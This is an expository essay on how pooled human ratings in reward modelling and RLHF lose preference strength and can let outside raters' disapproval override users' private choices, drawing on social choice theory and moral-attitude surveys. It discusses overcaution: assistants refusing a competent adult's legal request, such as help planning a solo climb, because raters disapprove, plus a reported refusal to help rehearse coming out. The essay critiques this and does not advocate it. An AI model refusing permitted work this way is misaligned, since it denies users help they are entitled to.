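Real reward models can't set each answer's score independently. They compute all scores from one set of adjustable numbers, so improving the fit on one pair can worsen it on another. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports a proof that a simple (linear) reward can rank one answer below another even when every rater prefers the first. Everybody in the example prefers B to C, but a restricted reward model might still rank C higher if doing so improved its fit on other comparisons.

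### How strongly people care

A rater's choice between two poems looks the same in the data whether she loves the winner or barely prefers it. To show why this matters, Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that advises high-school students on college admissions. Its developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from wealthier families and prefer other content, so the trained assistant omits it. The wealthier students save a little reading time, but the poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

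Suppose four in five users each lose 1 point of value from reading about the grant, and the rest each gain 50. Showing the information to everyone would gain 9.2 points per user on average, but 80% of comparisons would still favor leaving it out. The split would be the same if the users who benefit gained only half a point each.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average value of answers from such comparisons, however many it has. They also show that a pooled reward reflects an answer's averaged Borda count, which equals its average percentile in the raters' personal rankings, rather than the strength of their preferences. If a rater puts one poem above 99% of the others, she contributes 0.99 to its score, whether she loves it or finds it only slightly better than the rest.

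They checked this in a simulation where answers ran along a scale from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, everyone valued an answer at its place on the scale. Above 0.8, half the people valued it at twice its place and the other half valued it at 0. The answer at the top of the scale had the highest average value, 1, but an averaged Borda count of 0.55. An answer just below 0.8, which everyone valued at about 0.8, had a Borda count of about 0.9. The fitted reward followed the Borda count closely. Similarly, an ornate poem that delights half its readers but doesn't move the rest would lose to a poem that everyone finds acceptable.

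*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that data on which answer people prefer cannot settle trade-offs across prompts, because it does not record how strongly they prefer it. For example, one assistant might write better poems and another better climbing plans. Two users who agree on which poem and which plan are better would give identical ratings, even if one cares much more about poems and the other about climbing plans. The paper proposes measuring strength of preference by asking how much people would pay for the better answer, though this also depends on how much money they have.

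*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that people often qualified their wishes with "by default" or "if requested", and it argues that a comparison between two answers also has no way to record these conditions. For example, a climber may want warnings unless she says she has already checked the snowpack.

This does not mean that developers should always give strong preferences more weight. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. Some raters may also care intensely about how strangers spend their weekends, and the economist Amartya Sen's 1970 theorem on liberty depends on preferences of that kind.

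### How much average welfare pooling can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much users can lose when comparisons leave out the strength of their preferences. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each answer. Distortion is the highest average utility any permitted assistant could achieve, divided by the average the trained assistant achieves, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 2 means users might get half the utility they could have had. The idea comes from voting theory, where rankings are an imperfect way to find the option with the greatest total utility (*Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, 2025).

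In this model people choose somewhat randomly, more so when two answers are close in value. The size of the loss depends on how consistently they choose. This consistency is written here as k, because the original paper's symbol for it, β, is used here for the penalty weight. The table shows values calculated from the formulas that Gölz and colleagues prove.

| k | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee with one comparison per person | Upper limit for a pooled reward with no penalty |
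|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

More consistent raters make the problem worse, because inconsistency shows how strong a preference is. A rater who picks the plain poem only 55% of the time must care little about the difference. Once people nearly always pick their favourite, mild and strong preferences look alike.

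The proof of the third column uses a small group with strong tastes. Suppose that k = 5 and that 11% of readers get a utility of 1 from an elaborate sonnet and 0 from any other poem. The other 89% get 0 from the sonnet and 0.05 from each of the other poems. The minority nearly always picks the sonnet, while the majority picks the other poem only 56% of the time because its preference is weak. The sonnet therefore wins about half its comparisons, and so does every other poem. No method could pick out the sonnet from these data, even though its average utility is about two and a half times that of any other poem.

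A pooled reward can do much worse when training also penalises drift from the starting model. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three answers, a, b and c, in which raters see c in almost every comparison but the starting model almost never writes it. The scores of a and b then depend almost entirely on how each compares with c. A tiny minority's enthusiasm for b can lift its score above a's, even though most people get more from a. The penalty stops the assistant from switching to c, so it writes b, and the loss grows exponentially with k. This case requires comparison pairs that differ greatly from what the starting model writes. Developers often draw the pairs from that model instead, and Gölz and colleagues do not establish how bad the worst case is then.

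A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible distortion in the table, with or without the penalty. It trains the assistant without a single score, so that no permitted alternative would beat the assistant in more than half of their comparisons. In the three-poem example without a penalty, the assistant would write poem A.

These are worst cases, so they do not show how much users lose in practice. They also rest on comparing one person's utility with another's, and it is hard to say what would make a sonnet worth twenty times as much to one reader as a limerick is to another. The benchmark is also the best *single* policy for everyone, which is a weak standard on questions of taste. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an example in which half the users value only the first answer and half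 only the second. Any fixed mixture has an average utility of 0.5, while giving each user the answer they value yields 1.

Brodkey and colleagues then tried this on a real question of taste, using ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They simulated one comparison per person from the ratings, trained on the comparisons, and measured distortion in six overlapping groups, such as age groups and parents, using the ratings of people left out of training. One policy for everybody, trained by Nash learning, had a distortion of 1.28 in the group it served worst. A policy that could vary by group lowered this to 1.08. Serving the four coffees equally often, with no training, gave 1.12. Training one policy for everybody raised average welfare but lowered it for several groups.

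The pattern changed when the question had wrong answers. Brodkey and colleagues had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, play various people and rate six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", two of them false. Picking answers at random had the highest distortion, 1.74, compared with 1.36 for one trained policy and 1.07 for the policy that varied by group. Pooling helped here, probably in large part by filtering out the false answers.

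Both studies are exploratory. The researchers chose the coffee groups partly by looking at a sample of the data, no human rated the sky answers, and Nash learning is not the usual pooled reward. Still, the coffee result is evidence that the losses are not confined to contrived examples. (Brodkey and colleagues compare each group with its own best policy, which is a different goal from max-min training, where developers try to raise the worst-off group.)

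### When more raters do improve the estimate

The same arithmetic can also help the user. Suppose raters judge which of two knots holds better in an icy rope, and each has an independent 60% chance of being right. The comparisons again split 60/40, the gap is 0.405, and the assistant with β at 0.1 gives the majority's answer 98% of the time. This serves the climber better than relying on any single rater, because the majority of 100 raters is right about 97% of the time, and the majority of 1,000 is almost certain to be right.

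For the poem, more raters only sharpen the estimate that 60% of people prefer plain verse.

Pooling is sound when people share one set of preferences and differ only through random error. Xiao and colleagues prove that if all the choices reflect a single true reward, fitting the Bradley–Terry model to enough of them recovers it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even when people value an answer differently, the pooled reward still ranks answers by their average value, provided the differences are independent and have the same distribution for every answer. That condition might hold for two competent summaries of a page, but it fails for the poems if readers mostly agree about plain verse and either love or hate ornate verse.

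This doesn't rule out pooling ratings on matters of taste. Brodkey and colleagues show that the loss within a group almost disappears if nearly everyone in it has the same favourite. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) reports a related finding by Shirali and others, that pooled training departs from the average of individual choice probabilities by an amount that depends on how much preferences vary. It also matters whether raters' biases are independent, because adding more raters won't correct a bias that most of them share, such as a weakness for confident prose.

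### Telling noise from real difference

A developer can't tell from a 60/40 split whether raters saw little difference between two responses or had strong, opposing preferences. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that a Bradley–Terry reward can express disagreement only by shrinking the gap between two scores, so a strongly contested pair looks like a pair of near-equals.

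The rate at which raters agree also fails to distinguish the divided pool from a pool where everyone wavers and picks plain verse six times in ten. In both pools, two raters drawn at random make the same choice 52% of the time.

Asking each rater the same question twice distinguishes the two pools, because every rater in the divided pool repeats her first choice, while only 52% in the wavering pool do. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* notes more generally that one comparison per rater cannot distinguish indifferent raters from a population split evenly between strong opposing tastes. Two comparisons per rater can reveal the mix of tastes, under fairly mild conditions on how preferences relate to the features of answers. The survey adds that the time a rater takes to choose may also indicate how strong her preference is.

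Repeating the same comparison many times would reveal still more. If a rater picked the plain poem nine times in ten, her utility gap between the poems would be ln 9, or about 2.2, compared with 0.4 for someone who picked it six times in ten. Gölz and colleagues note that enough repeats of every comparison would recover one person's utilities, apart from a constant added to all of them. But the developer would have to keep track of who made which choice. They show that because an ordinary pooled reward discards that record, it has the same lower limit on distortion even when each person supplies several comparisons.

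Repeats also have limits. A rater who remembers her first choice may repeat it to be consistent. If she picks the plain poem every time, her choices show that she strongly prefers it, but not how strongly. The calculation also assumes that everyone is equally decisive, so a decisive person with mild tastes would appear to have strong ones. And a rater who always picks the longer poem out of laziness would give the same answers as one who loves long poems.

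Researchers have tried to detect disagreement without repeated ratings by estimating a spread of scores for each answer as well as an average. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained such a model on Anthropic's ratings, where some workers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The answers accounted for 89% of the estimated variation in value in the helpfulness ratings and 77% in the harmlessness ratings, but only 53% when the researchers mixed the two without labels. The drop indicated that something was missing from the mixed data, but the method could not identify what, because the spread covers careless errors as well as differences in taste or in the task.

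Fang and colleagues prove that comparisons alone don't determine the size of these spreads, because doubling every average and every spread leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. They therefore add two rough judgements of each answer on its own, which amount to sorting answers into good, normal and bad. These would help distinguish a pool divided over an ornate poem, which would call it good or bad, from a lukewarm pool, which would mostly call it normal. In their experiments, however, the rough judgements came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges, so they reflected whatever those models had learned about taste.

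## Theory: majority judgement and the private sphere

If 60 raters in 100 think the climber should stay at home, a pooled reward could capture the majority's view perfectly and still leave open the moral question of whether that view should affect the help she gets. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin and the economist Amartya Sen worked on this problem in the 1970s, because elections and welfare economics also add up people's preferences regardless of what those preferences are about.

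### External preferences

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which are for one's own enjoyment of some good or opportunity, from external preferences, which are about what other people should get. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, quotes Dworkin's example of a state law school that excludes black applicants. A white applicant may support the policy because it improves his own chances of admission, which is a personal preference, or because he despises black people, which is an external one. External preferences can also be friendly, as when someone is glad that strangers succeed, and slightly more so when they come from his own town.

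Dworkin thought that anyone who adds up preferences should leave out external ones, meaning preferences about what other people should have, because counting them is a form of double counting. Suppose 100 people vote on how an assistant should write poems. Forty-five of them ask for poems and like them ornate, and 40 ask for poems and like them plain. The other 15 never ask for poems, but they think ornate verse is pretentious and that nobody should be encouraged to read it. Ornate verse wins by 45 to 40 if only personal preferences count, but plain verse wins by 55 to 45 if everyone votes. The 15 people with nothing at stake change the result because they disapprove of other people's taste. In Dworkin's view, your chance of getting what you want may depend on what other people want for themselves, but not on how much they respect your way of life.

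The main objection to Dworkin's charge of "double counting" is that nobody in this vote counted twice. The 15 cast one vote each, and ignoring those votes would leave them with none. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart therefore called Dworkin's proposal "undercounting" and said it denies equal respect to people who hold external preferences. Chang agrees that Dworkin's phrase begs the question, since counting external preferences looks like double counting only to someone who has already decided that they shouldn't count. Dworkin later said he had used the phrase to summarise his argument, not to make it.

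Dworkin's fuller argument concerns a Nazi who wants Jews to have fewer of their preferences satisfied because they are Jews. Everyone's preferences are added up because everyone matters equally, and the Nazi's preference conflicts with this. Dworkin concludes that a person who adds up preferences for this reason cannot consistently count the Nazi's. Chang thinks this goes slightly too far, because one could believe the Nazi is wrong, argue with him and still count his preference. But anyone who did so would be acting partly as a pollster. She would make some people's lives worse to satisfy beliefs she considers false, merely because those beliefs are popular. Chang excludes external preferences because they are partial and the calculation is supposed to be impartial. This seems the better argument, and it also covers favouritism that is not based on a political theory.

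Giving external preferences a small weight would not be enough. Chang points out that however much we discount a majority's wish to persecute a minority, the wish still prevails if there are enough persecutors per victim. Likewise, if each stranger's disapproval of the climb counts for a thousandth of what the climb is worth to the climber, 1,001 strangers outweigh her, and a smaller weight only raises the number needed. Pooled comparisons put her at a greater disadvantage, because they count a rater's faint disapproval as much as her lifelong ambition.

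According to the *Preference* entry in The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy, critics doubt that anyone can draw a clear line between the two kinds of preference. Chang thinks Dworkin drew it in the wrong place. Dworkin would also exclude a preference about one's own life if it rests on a moral belief about others, such as an ascetic's wish to consume less so that others can have more. By that rule, an assistant planning the climb could disregard the climber's refusal to fly to the mountains if it is for the sake of people whom climate change will harm. Chang would count her refusal, because it concerns her own journey, and would exclude only a demand that other climbers take the train too. Chang's version suits self-regarding matters better, since people often plan their own lives on moral grounds.

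### Sen's theorem

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, starts from the complaint that majority voting is illiberal. In his examples, society should let you have pink walls if you like them, and sleep on your back or your belly, even if a majority is "nosey enough" to object. He then proves that even a very modest respect for liberty can conflict with a rule that follows the group only when it is unanimous, so the problem does not depend on majority voting.

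The theorem says that no method of choosing for a group can satisfy all three of these conditions:

1. Unrestricted domain: the method must work whatever preferences people happen to have.
2. The Pareto principle: if everybody prefers one option to another, the group must not choose the second when the first is available.
3. Minimal liberalism: at least two people must each have the final say over at least one pair of options that differ only in something private to them.

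Sen's example involves one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes, and two people known as Prude and Lewd. Prude would rather not read the book, but the thought of Lewd enjoying it distresses him so much that he would read it himself to prevent that. Lewd would like to read it, but he would enjoy Prude's discomfort at reading it even more.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
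|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

If the choice is between Prude reading the book and nobody reading it, the only difference is what Prude reads. The choice is therefore his, and "nobody" beats "Prude". If the choice is between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it, Lewd decides, and "Lewd" beats "nobody". Both would rather Prude read it than Lewd, so by the Pareto principle "Prude" beats "Lewd". Each option loses to one of the others, so any choice the group makes overrides either one person's private decision or a preference that both share.

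The cycle depends on the external preferences. If Prude cared only about his own reading, he would have no reason to prefer reading the book himself to letting Lewd read it, and the unanimous preference would disappear. According to the science blog Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has since proved that the conflict can arise even when people are allowed to describe and understand the same options differently.

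A pooled reward that ranks answers by Borda count satisfies the Pareto principle, because if everybody prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher score. It must therefore violate liberty in some cases, including this one. Fitted to these two rankings, it would put "Prude reads it" first, "nobody" second and "Lewd reads it" last, which overrides both men's wishes about their own reading.

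### Whether the theorem rules out training on ratings

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies Sen's theorem to RLHF. He claims that a model trained democratically on ratings, with all raters and users treated alike, cannot respect every user's private preferences, even if the raters perfectly represent the users. He concludes that RLHF cannot produce a universally aligned assistant and recommends that developers instead build models for particular tasks or groups.

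To illustrate the conflict, Mishra imagines two raters and three possible outputs about a political party. Output 1 calls the party fascist, output 2 says it is not fascist, and output 3 says its agenda is complicated and fits neither description. Rater A strongly dislikes the party but would rather stay neutral than reveal her politics, so she ranks the outputs 3, 1, 2. Rater B is happy to defend the party and ranks them 2, 3, 1. According to Mishra, under liberal values, output 3 should rank above output 1 because nobody should force A to reveal her views, and output 2 should rank above output 3 because B feels strongly and should have his say. He says this is inconsistent with the Pareto principle.

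The rankings Mishra prints do not produce an inconsistency. Both raters prefer output 3 to output 1, so the Pareto principle agrees with his first liberal judgement. The second puts output 2 above output 3, so the resulting order is 2, 3, 1, with no cycle. The raters disagree about outputs 1 and 2, so the Pareto principle doesn't apply to that pair, and Mishra gives neither rater the right to decide it. The group can therefore choose output 2 without violating any of the conditions.

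Sen's cycle would return if B ranked the outputs 1, 2, 3 and A had the right to choose between 1 and 3. But B would then most want the assistant to call the party fascist, which is the opposite of the view Mishra gives him. The cycle would also return with the printed rankings if A had the right to choose between 1 and 2, but it is hard to see why she should have that right. What an assistant tells the public about a political party isn't private to A or to B, so the example would be a poor illustration of a private sphere even if the rankings produced the cycle.

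Sen's theorem still holds, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Mishra draws. He writes that training a model for everyone will always violate some private preferences. Sen proved that no method avoids the conflict for *every possible* set of preferences, so a method might still avoid it for the preferences people actually have.

### An assistant that answers each user differently

The theorem also applies differently when users can receive different answers. In Sen's framework, people rank whole social states, which *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (2009), a set of lecture slides on his article, calls "complete descriptions of society". For an assistant, such a description must include what every user receives.

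Suppose there are two users, Ann, who likes plain verse, and Ben, who likes ornate verse. If the assistant has to write in one style for everybody, the only possible states are that both get plain poems or both get ornate ones. These states differ in what both users read, so neither user has a private choice for minimal liberalism to protect. One of them will get the wrong poem, but that follows from having a single style and doesn't require Sen's theorem.

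If the assistant can write differently for each of them, there are four possible states, and each user can have the final say over their own poem. Ann gets a plain one and Ben gets an ornate one. As long as neither cares what the other reads, no other state is better for either of them, so this choice satisfies both the Pareto principle and minimal liberalism. The same reasoning would apply to a million users.

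Strong external preferences can bring the conflict back. Suppose Ann thinks ornate verse is so bad for people that she would read it herself to keep it from Ben. Ben is so eager to improve Ann's taste that he would put up with plain verse if she read the ornate kind.

| Ann's poem | Ben's poem | Why the group can't choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | Ben would choose ornate for himself |
| Ornate | Ornate | Ann would choose plain for herself |
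| Ornate | Plain | Each would choose the other style for themselves |
| Plain | Ornate | Both would rather swap |

But a developer faces this conflict only if it collects and counts preferences about other people's poems. Ann rates plain verse higher for her own poems, and Ben rates ornate verse higher for his. If the developer uses each person's ratings only for that person's answers, it never has to decide whether Ann's views on Ben's reading should count. Mishra's proposed models for narrower groups would only partly avoid the conflict, because members of a group can still disagree about verse. The argument also assumes that an answer affects only the person who receives it, which is true enough of a poem but not of every climbing route.

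Sen's exact conflict would be rare in a large pool anyway, because it requires everybody to share a preference. A majority can interfere in private life much more easily. The 60 raters who disapprove of the climb don't have to feel as strongly as Ann does about protecting Ben. Mild disapproval is enough if the developer pools their ratings and applies the result to the climber. Sen's initial complaint about majority voting is therefore a greater worry for ratings than his theorem.

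### The ways out and what they cost

The philosopher Allan Gibbard argued in 1974 that Sen's rights are too rigid because their owners cannot give them up. Karni, in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, describes Gibbard's approach as giving each person a say over certain social states and letting them give that say away. Prude and Lewd could then agree that Prude will read the book and Lewd won't. Since both consent, nobody has lost any liberty, and the outcome is the one they both prefer.

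The climber could make a similar bargain. Her husband might agree to sell his motorcycle if she gives up solo routes for the winter, and she might tell her assistant to refuse any request for help with them until spring. The assistant would then have a good reason to refuse. The disapproval of 60 raters is different, because she has never met them and they have offered her nothing. A developer who treats their majority as decisive waives her right without her consent.

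Sen objected that Gibbard's approach sacrifices liberty whenever it conflicts with the Pareto principle. Chang replies that it does so only when the owner of the right prefers the trade, and that stopping him would be paternalistic. Sen also argued that the contract would be hard to enforce, since Lewd can't make sure that Prude reads the book. The climber's husband would have the same trouble if she could open a different assistant. Chang considers this a practical difficulty that has no bearing on whether the trade would be good. But the practical difficulties are considerable, and he cites Karni's point that people who cheat can manipulate the scheme. For example, someone might ask for terrifying routes he doesn't intend to climb, so that his family will offer him something to stop.

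Sen's last objection was that Prude or Lewd might refuse the trade on principle, even if it would make both happier. Chang answers that if one of them refuses, they don't both prefer the trade, all things considered, so the Pareto principle doesn't require it.

Robert Nozick, a libertarian philosopher, dealt with the conflict by excluding rights from the vote. People first exercise their rights, which fixes certain features of the world, and a group may then vote on whatever is left, if anything. For the climb, the developer would decide in advance that a competent adult can get help with a legal route, and would ask raters only about matters such as which of two plans is clearer.

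One drawback is that everyone may end up with an outcome they all like less than another. Lewd will read the book, although both men would rather Prude did, unless they agree otherwise. This drawback is probably small for an assistant, because raters are seldom unanimous. A bigger problem is that somebody has to decide beforehand what counts as private. For the climb, that depends on circumstances the developer may not know about, such as whether the climber has dependent children.

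According to Reddy's undergraduate essay, *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values*, Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit have proposed a compromise in which AI systems would follow the values on which society broadly agrees and fall back on fundamental rights where it doesn't. Reddy objects, following Mishra, that rights could still conflict with the Pareto principle. The objection is correct in principle, because Prude and Lewd disagree about both private choices and agree about the remaining comparison, and that combination produces the cycle. The compromise therefore needs a further rule about whether rights or the Pareto principle gives way. Nozick would always give rights priority. Sen would set the Pareto principle aside only in some cases, when the shared preference rests on illiberal motives.

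Other philosophers and economists would exclude some preferences before adding up the rest. The political theorist Robert Goodin called rules that do this "input filters". The utilitarian economist John Harsanyi proposed excluding preferences that stem from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. On his view, a spiteful person still belongs to the moral community, but the hostile part of his personality should not count. Harsanyi at first included altruistic preferences, but later agreed with Dworkin that all external preferences should be excluded.

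In the case of the climb, Harsanyi's earlier filter would remove a rater who resents people with enough free time to climb mountains, but keep the climber's mother's fear that her daughter will die. His later filter would also remove the mother's fear, although she cares far more than any rater does. The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell reject such filters and would count even the resentful rater, because they think social welfare includes every satisfaction people get.

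Filtering doesn't remove the conflict with the Pareto principle. If only personal preferences count, the best outcome is for Lewd to read the book, although both men would rather he didn't. Chang notes that the conflict would disappear if the Pareto principle were also limited to personal preferences. He prefers to apply the principle to all preferences and to let people waive their rights, as Gibbard does.

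A filter can also remove preferences that most people would want to keep. *Aggregation* calls external preferences "nosy", and one of its examples is the wish that strangers should not see instructions for building a bomb. A calculation that covered everyone could safely ignore this wish, because it would still count the potential victims' own preference for staying alive. But those victims are unlikely to be among the few dozen contractors who rate a company's answers, so the raters' concern for strangers may be the only way the victims' interests enter the data. Filtering is much less dangerous on self-regarding matters, where few other people could be harmed.

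Stanford's *Whose?*, a textbook chapter on fairness in learning from preferences, distinguishes the same two kinds of assistance. Liberal assistance follows each user's preferences about their own outcomes, while illiberal assistance enforces a community's standards. In its example, an assistant helps academics write peer reviews. If it helps a harsh reviewer to be consistently harsh, authors suffer, perhaps most of all those he is biased against. If it steers every reviewer towards the community's idea of a good review, it may suppress unusual voices. The chapter recommends liberal assistance by default, with exceptions for harm to third parties, preferences people form when exhausted or manipulated, and choices that do collective damage. A poem would nearly always fall under the default, and so would the climb, unless the climber seemed unfit to judge the risk.

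### Mixed motives in a single rating

All of this assumes a developer can tell which preferences are external. Dworkin thought voting cannot reveal this, because a vote merges a person's own interests with her views about how other people should live. Ratings have the same defect. Suppose 100 raters compare a detailed route for the solo climb with a polite refusal, and 60 choose the refusal. Twenty do so because the route's breezy prose irritates them, 25 because they fear the climber will get hurt, and 15 because they think it is wrong to risk one's life for fun.

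If the developer could leave out the 15 who disapprove, the refusal would still win, by 45 to 40. If it also left out the 25 who were worried, the route would win by 40 to 20. But the 60 choices are identical in the data, so the developer can't tell which to leave out. A real rater may also have all three motives at once and not know which one decided their choice.

It isn't clear that the developer should leave out the worried raters. *Aggregation* distinguishes paternalism, which overrides people's choices for their own sake, from nosiness, which overrides them for the sake of the person who objects. It notes that an assistant's refusals often serve both purposes. Some of the 25 may know more than the climber. If one of them noticed that the plan allows too little time for the descent, her rating contains information the climber would want. Another may know nothing about mountains and only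 feel nervous for strangers.

The problem is worse than in an election, where most voters have at least some stake in the result, because a third-person rater will never use the answer she is judging. If she rates by what she wants the climber to get, her rating is an external preference by definition, even if she means well. A strict filter would therefore remove almost everything from a third-person dataset except the ratings in which raters were trying to guess what the user wanted.

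Developers could ask raters for their reasons, which would probably help with obvious cases such as the irritating prose. But a rater who disapproves of solo climbing can easily write "unsafe", and may sincerely believe that was her reason. Chang reports that Dworkin gave up on separating distaste from moral condemnation in the case of pornography because the two are too closely entangled. First-person ratings avoid most of this difficulty, since even a climber who dislikes her own plan on moral grounds is expressing a preference about her own climb.

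Dworkin's solution for democracies was to consider the subject of a vote instead of trying to identify voters' motives. He argued that certain liberties, such as free expression and free choice in sexual relations, should be rights that a majority can't vote away, because external preferences, meaning preferences about other people's lives, are especially likely to decide votes on those subjects. A developer could treat ratings in a similar way, but it would first need to know on which subjects raters' views of other people's lives decide the result.

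## Surveys and multi-rater datasets: how people differ over personal questions

Pollsters have long asked people what they think of other people's private lives, so opinion surveys can help identify subjects on which raters' disapproval could decide the result. *In 25-Country Survey, Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (Evans, Lesage and colleagues, 2026) is the newest large comparison from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and reports answers that more than 30,000 adults gave between January and May 2025. Respondents could call each of nine behaviours morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. The table shows the percentage who chose "morally unacceptable" (in the United States, "morally wrong") in six of the countries.

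| | Drinking alcohol | Gambling | Using marijuana | Homosexuality | Getting a divorce | Using contraceptives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 7 | 32 | 59 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Japan | 9 | 40 | 70 | 21 | 7 | 6 |
| United States | 16 | 29 | 23 | 39 | 23 | 8 |
| India | 76 | 83 | 81 | 59 | 65 | 48 |
| Nigeria | 56 | 72 | 83 | 96 | 55 | 47 |
| Indonesia | 83 | 89 | 91 | 93 | 45 | 28 |

Disapproval of homosexuality ranges from 5% to 96% across countries. The countries also don't fall on one scale from permissive to strict. Swedes object to homosexuality much less often than Americans do, but they object to marijuana more than twice as often. Indians are more likely than Indonesians to condemn divorce and less likely to condemn homosexuality. A developer therefore couldn't adapt an assistant to each country by adjusting a single setting for strictness.

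Some of the variation may come from how Pew collected the answers. Interviewers met people face to face in India, Nigeria and Indonesia but telephoned them in Sweden and Japan, and people may give more conventional answers to a stranger in the room. But this difference is unlikely to account for a gap of 90 points.

Extramarital affairs drew the most disapproval overall. In the median country 77% of adults called them unacceptable, and at least half did in every country. Of the behaviours listed, affairs also most clearly break an obligation to a particular person, so Mill would not have counted them as self-regarding.

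These percentages describe whole countries, but an assistant answers only the people who ask it a given question. An Indonesian who asks which wine goes with grilled fish is probably among the 17% who did not call drinking unacceptable, unless she is buying the wine for a guest. The same goes for a Nigerian man who asks for advice about his boyfriend. Asking about private conduct is evidence that a person doesn't share the general disapproval of it, so even a representative panel of their compatriots could be a poor guide to what they want.

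Moral attitudes also change. Between 2013 and 2025, the share of Kenyans who said divorce was wrong fell from 59% to 30%, while in India it rose from 53% to 65%. Old ratings on subjects like divorce could misrepresent even the population that gave them.

### Divisions inside one country

Raters within a single country would still disagree a good deal. *What Do Americans Consider Immoral?* (Evans and Corichi, 2026) covers 15 behaviours, and the US public splits almost evenly on some of them. Viewing pornography is morally wrong to 52% of adults, acceptable to 15%, and not a moral issue to 32%. Among white evangelical Protestants, 80% call it wrong, compared with 28% of people with no religion.

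Age and party together divide people even more sharply than either does alone. Among Democrats under 30, 14% say homosexuality is wrong, compared with 65% of Republicans aged 65 or over (both groups include people who lean towards the party). This 51-point gap is wider than the one between Sweden and the United States. But more of the young Democrats say being extremely rich is immoral (48%, compared with 5% of the older Republicans).

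On other subjects, most Americans have no moral objection. Half say gambling is not a moral issue, and another 20% call it acceptable. About 63% have no moral problem with patients ending their lives with a doctor's help, but more than a third of a representative panel of American raters might still start out opposed.

The World Values Survey asks people around the world to rate how justifiable a behaviour is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Euronews (2023), citing the survey, reported that 87% of Icelanders accepted homosexuality, compared with 7% of Romanians and about 9% of Russians. King's College London's *UK now among most socially liberal of countries* reports from the survey's British results that attitudes to suicide have softened, although the vast majority of Britons still call it unjustifiable. The survey's organisers began its eighth wave in January 2024 and plan to finish it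 in 2026.

### What "morally wrong" leaves open

People can think a choice is wrong and still think others should be allowed to make it. Pollsters have asked about this most directly in the case of abortion. In *America's Abortion Quandary* (2022), Pew Research Center asked people who considered abortion wrong in at least some cases whether it should ever be legal even when it is wrong. Of all American adults, 48% said it should sometimes be legal in those cases, and 22% said it should be illegal whenever it is wrong. Most of the rest were not asked because they did not consider abortion wrong. The more tolerant answer was also more common among Republicans and among white evangelicals.

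Abortion is a hard test of whether people separate moral questions from legal ones, because many opponents believe it kills someone. One in three Americans said that two statements both described their views at least somewhat well: that the fetus is a person with rights, and that the decision should belong solely to the pregnant woman. In January 2026, 52% of Americans still told Pew that the second statement described their views very or extremely well (ABC News, 2026). People who can separate the moral question from the legal one when they think a life is at stake can probably do so at least as easily for gambling or divorce.

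None of these surveys included a question about what an assistant should do. Someone who thinks gambling is wrong might prefer an assistant that refuses to explain the odds at roulette, or one that explains them so clearly that the user decides not to play. She might also think a stranger's gambling is none of her business. A person with no moral objection to a solo winter climb can still give the plan a low rating because it frightens her. Moral surveys identify the subjects on which external preferences are common, but they don't show how often those preferences would determine a rating. To find that out, researchers need people's judgements of actual answers.

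### PRISM and what people ask for

For PRISM, a dataset released in 2024, 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries held their own conversations with language models and compared the replies. The participants included samples matched to the British and American censuses. These are first-person ratings, because people judged answers to their own questions. But only one person rated the replies to each prompt, and the typical participant had six conversations. If one participant preferred a plain poem and another an ornate one, they had usually asked for different poems, so their choices don't show how much they would disagree about the same pair.

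PRISM's participants also described in their own words how an assistant should always behave. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* sorts these descriptions by the values they mention. Truthfulness came up in 49% of them, and no other value came up in more than 23%. The study concludes from this that different people want different things.

This conclusion is too strong for most of the values on the list. Participants spent a median of 13 minutes on about 20 questions, and their descriptions averaged 40 words, so they wrote down what came to mind first. Someone who forgets to mention politeness isn't asking for rudeness. Of the 1,500 participants, 331 asked for a polite assistant and 4 asked for the opposite. Nobody asked for falsehoods, but people meant different things by truth. Some wanted the consensus of experts, and others wanted facts that experts would rather not discuss.

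Better evidence of disagreement comes from features that some people request and others reject. 131 people supported an assistant that behaves like a human being, and 76 opposed it. Some wanted it to provide emotional support, or even create an illusion of empathy, while others found the idea creepy or feared that it would replace human relationships. Safety restrictions had 106 supporters and 38 opponents, one of whom complained that a model had refused to help them rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent. Both disputes are largely about what people want in their own conversations, and two users could have opposite settings without interfering with each other.

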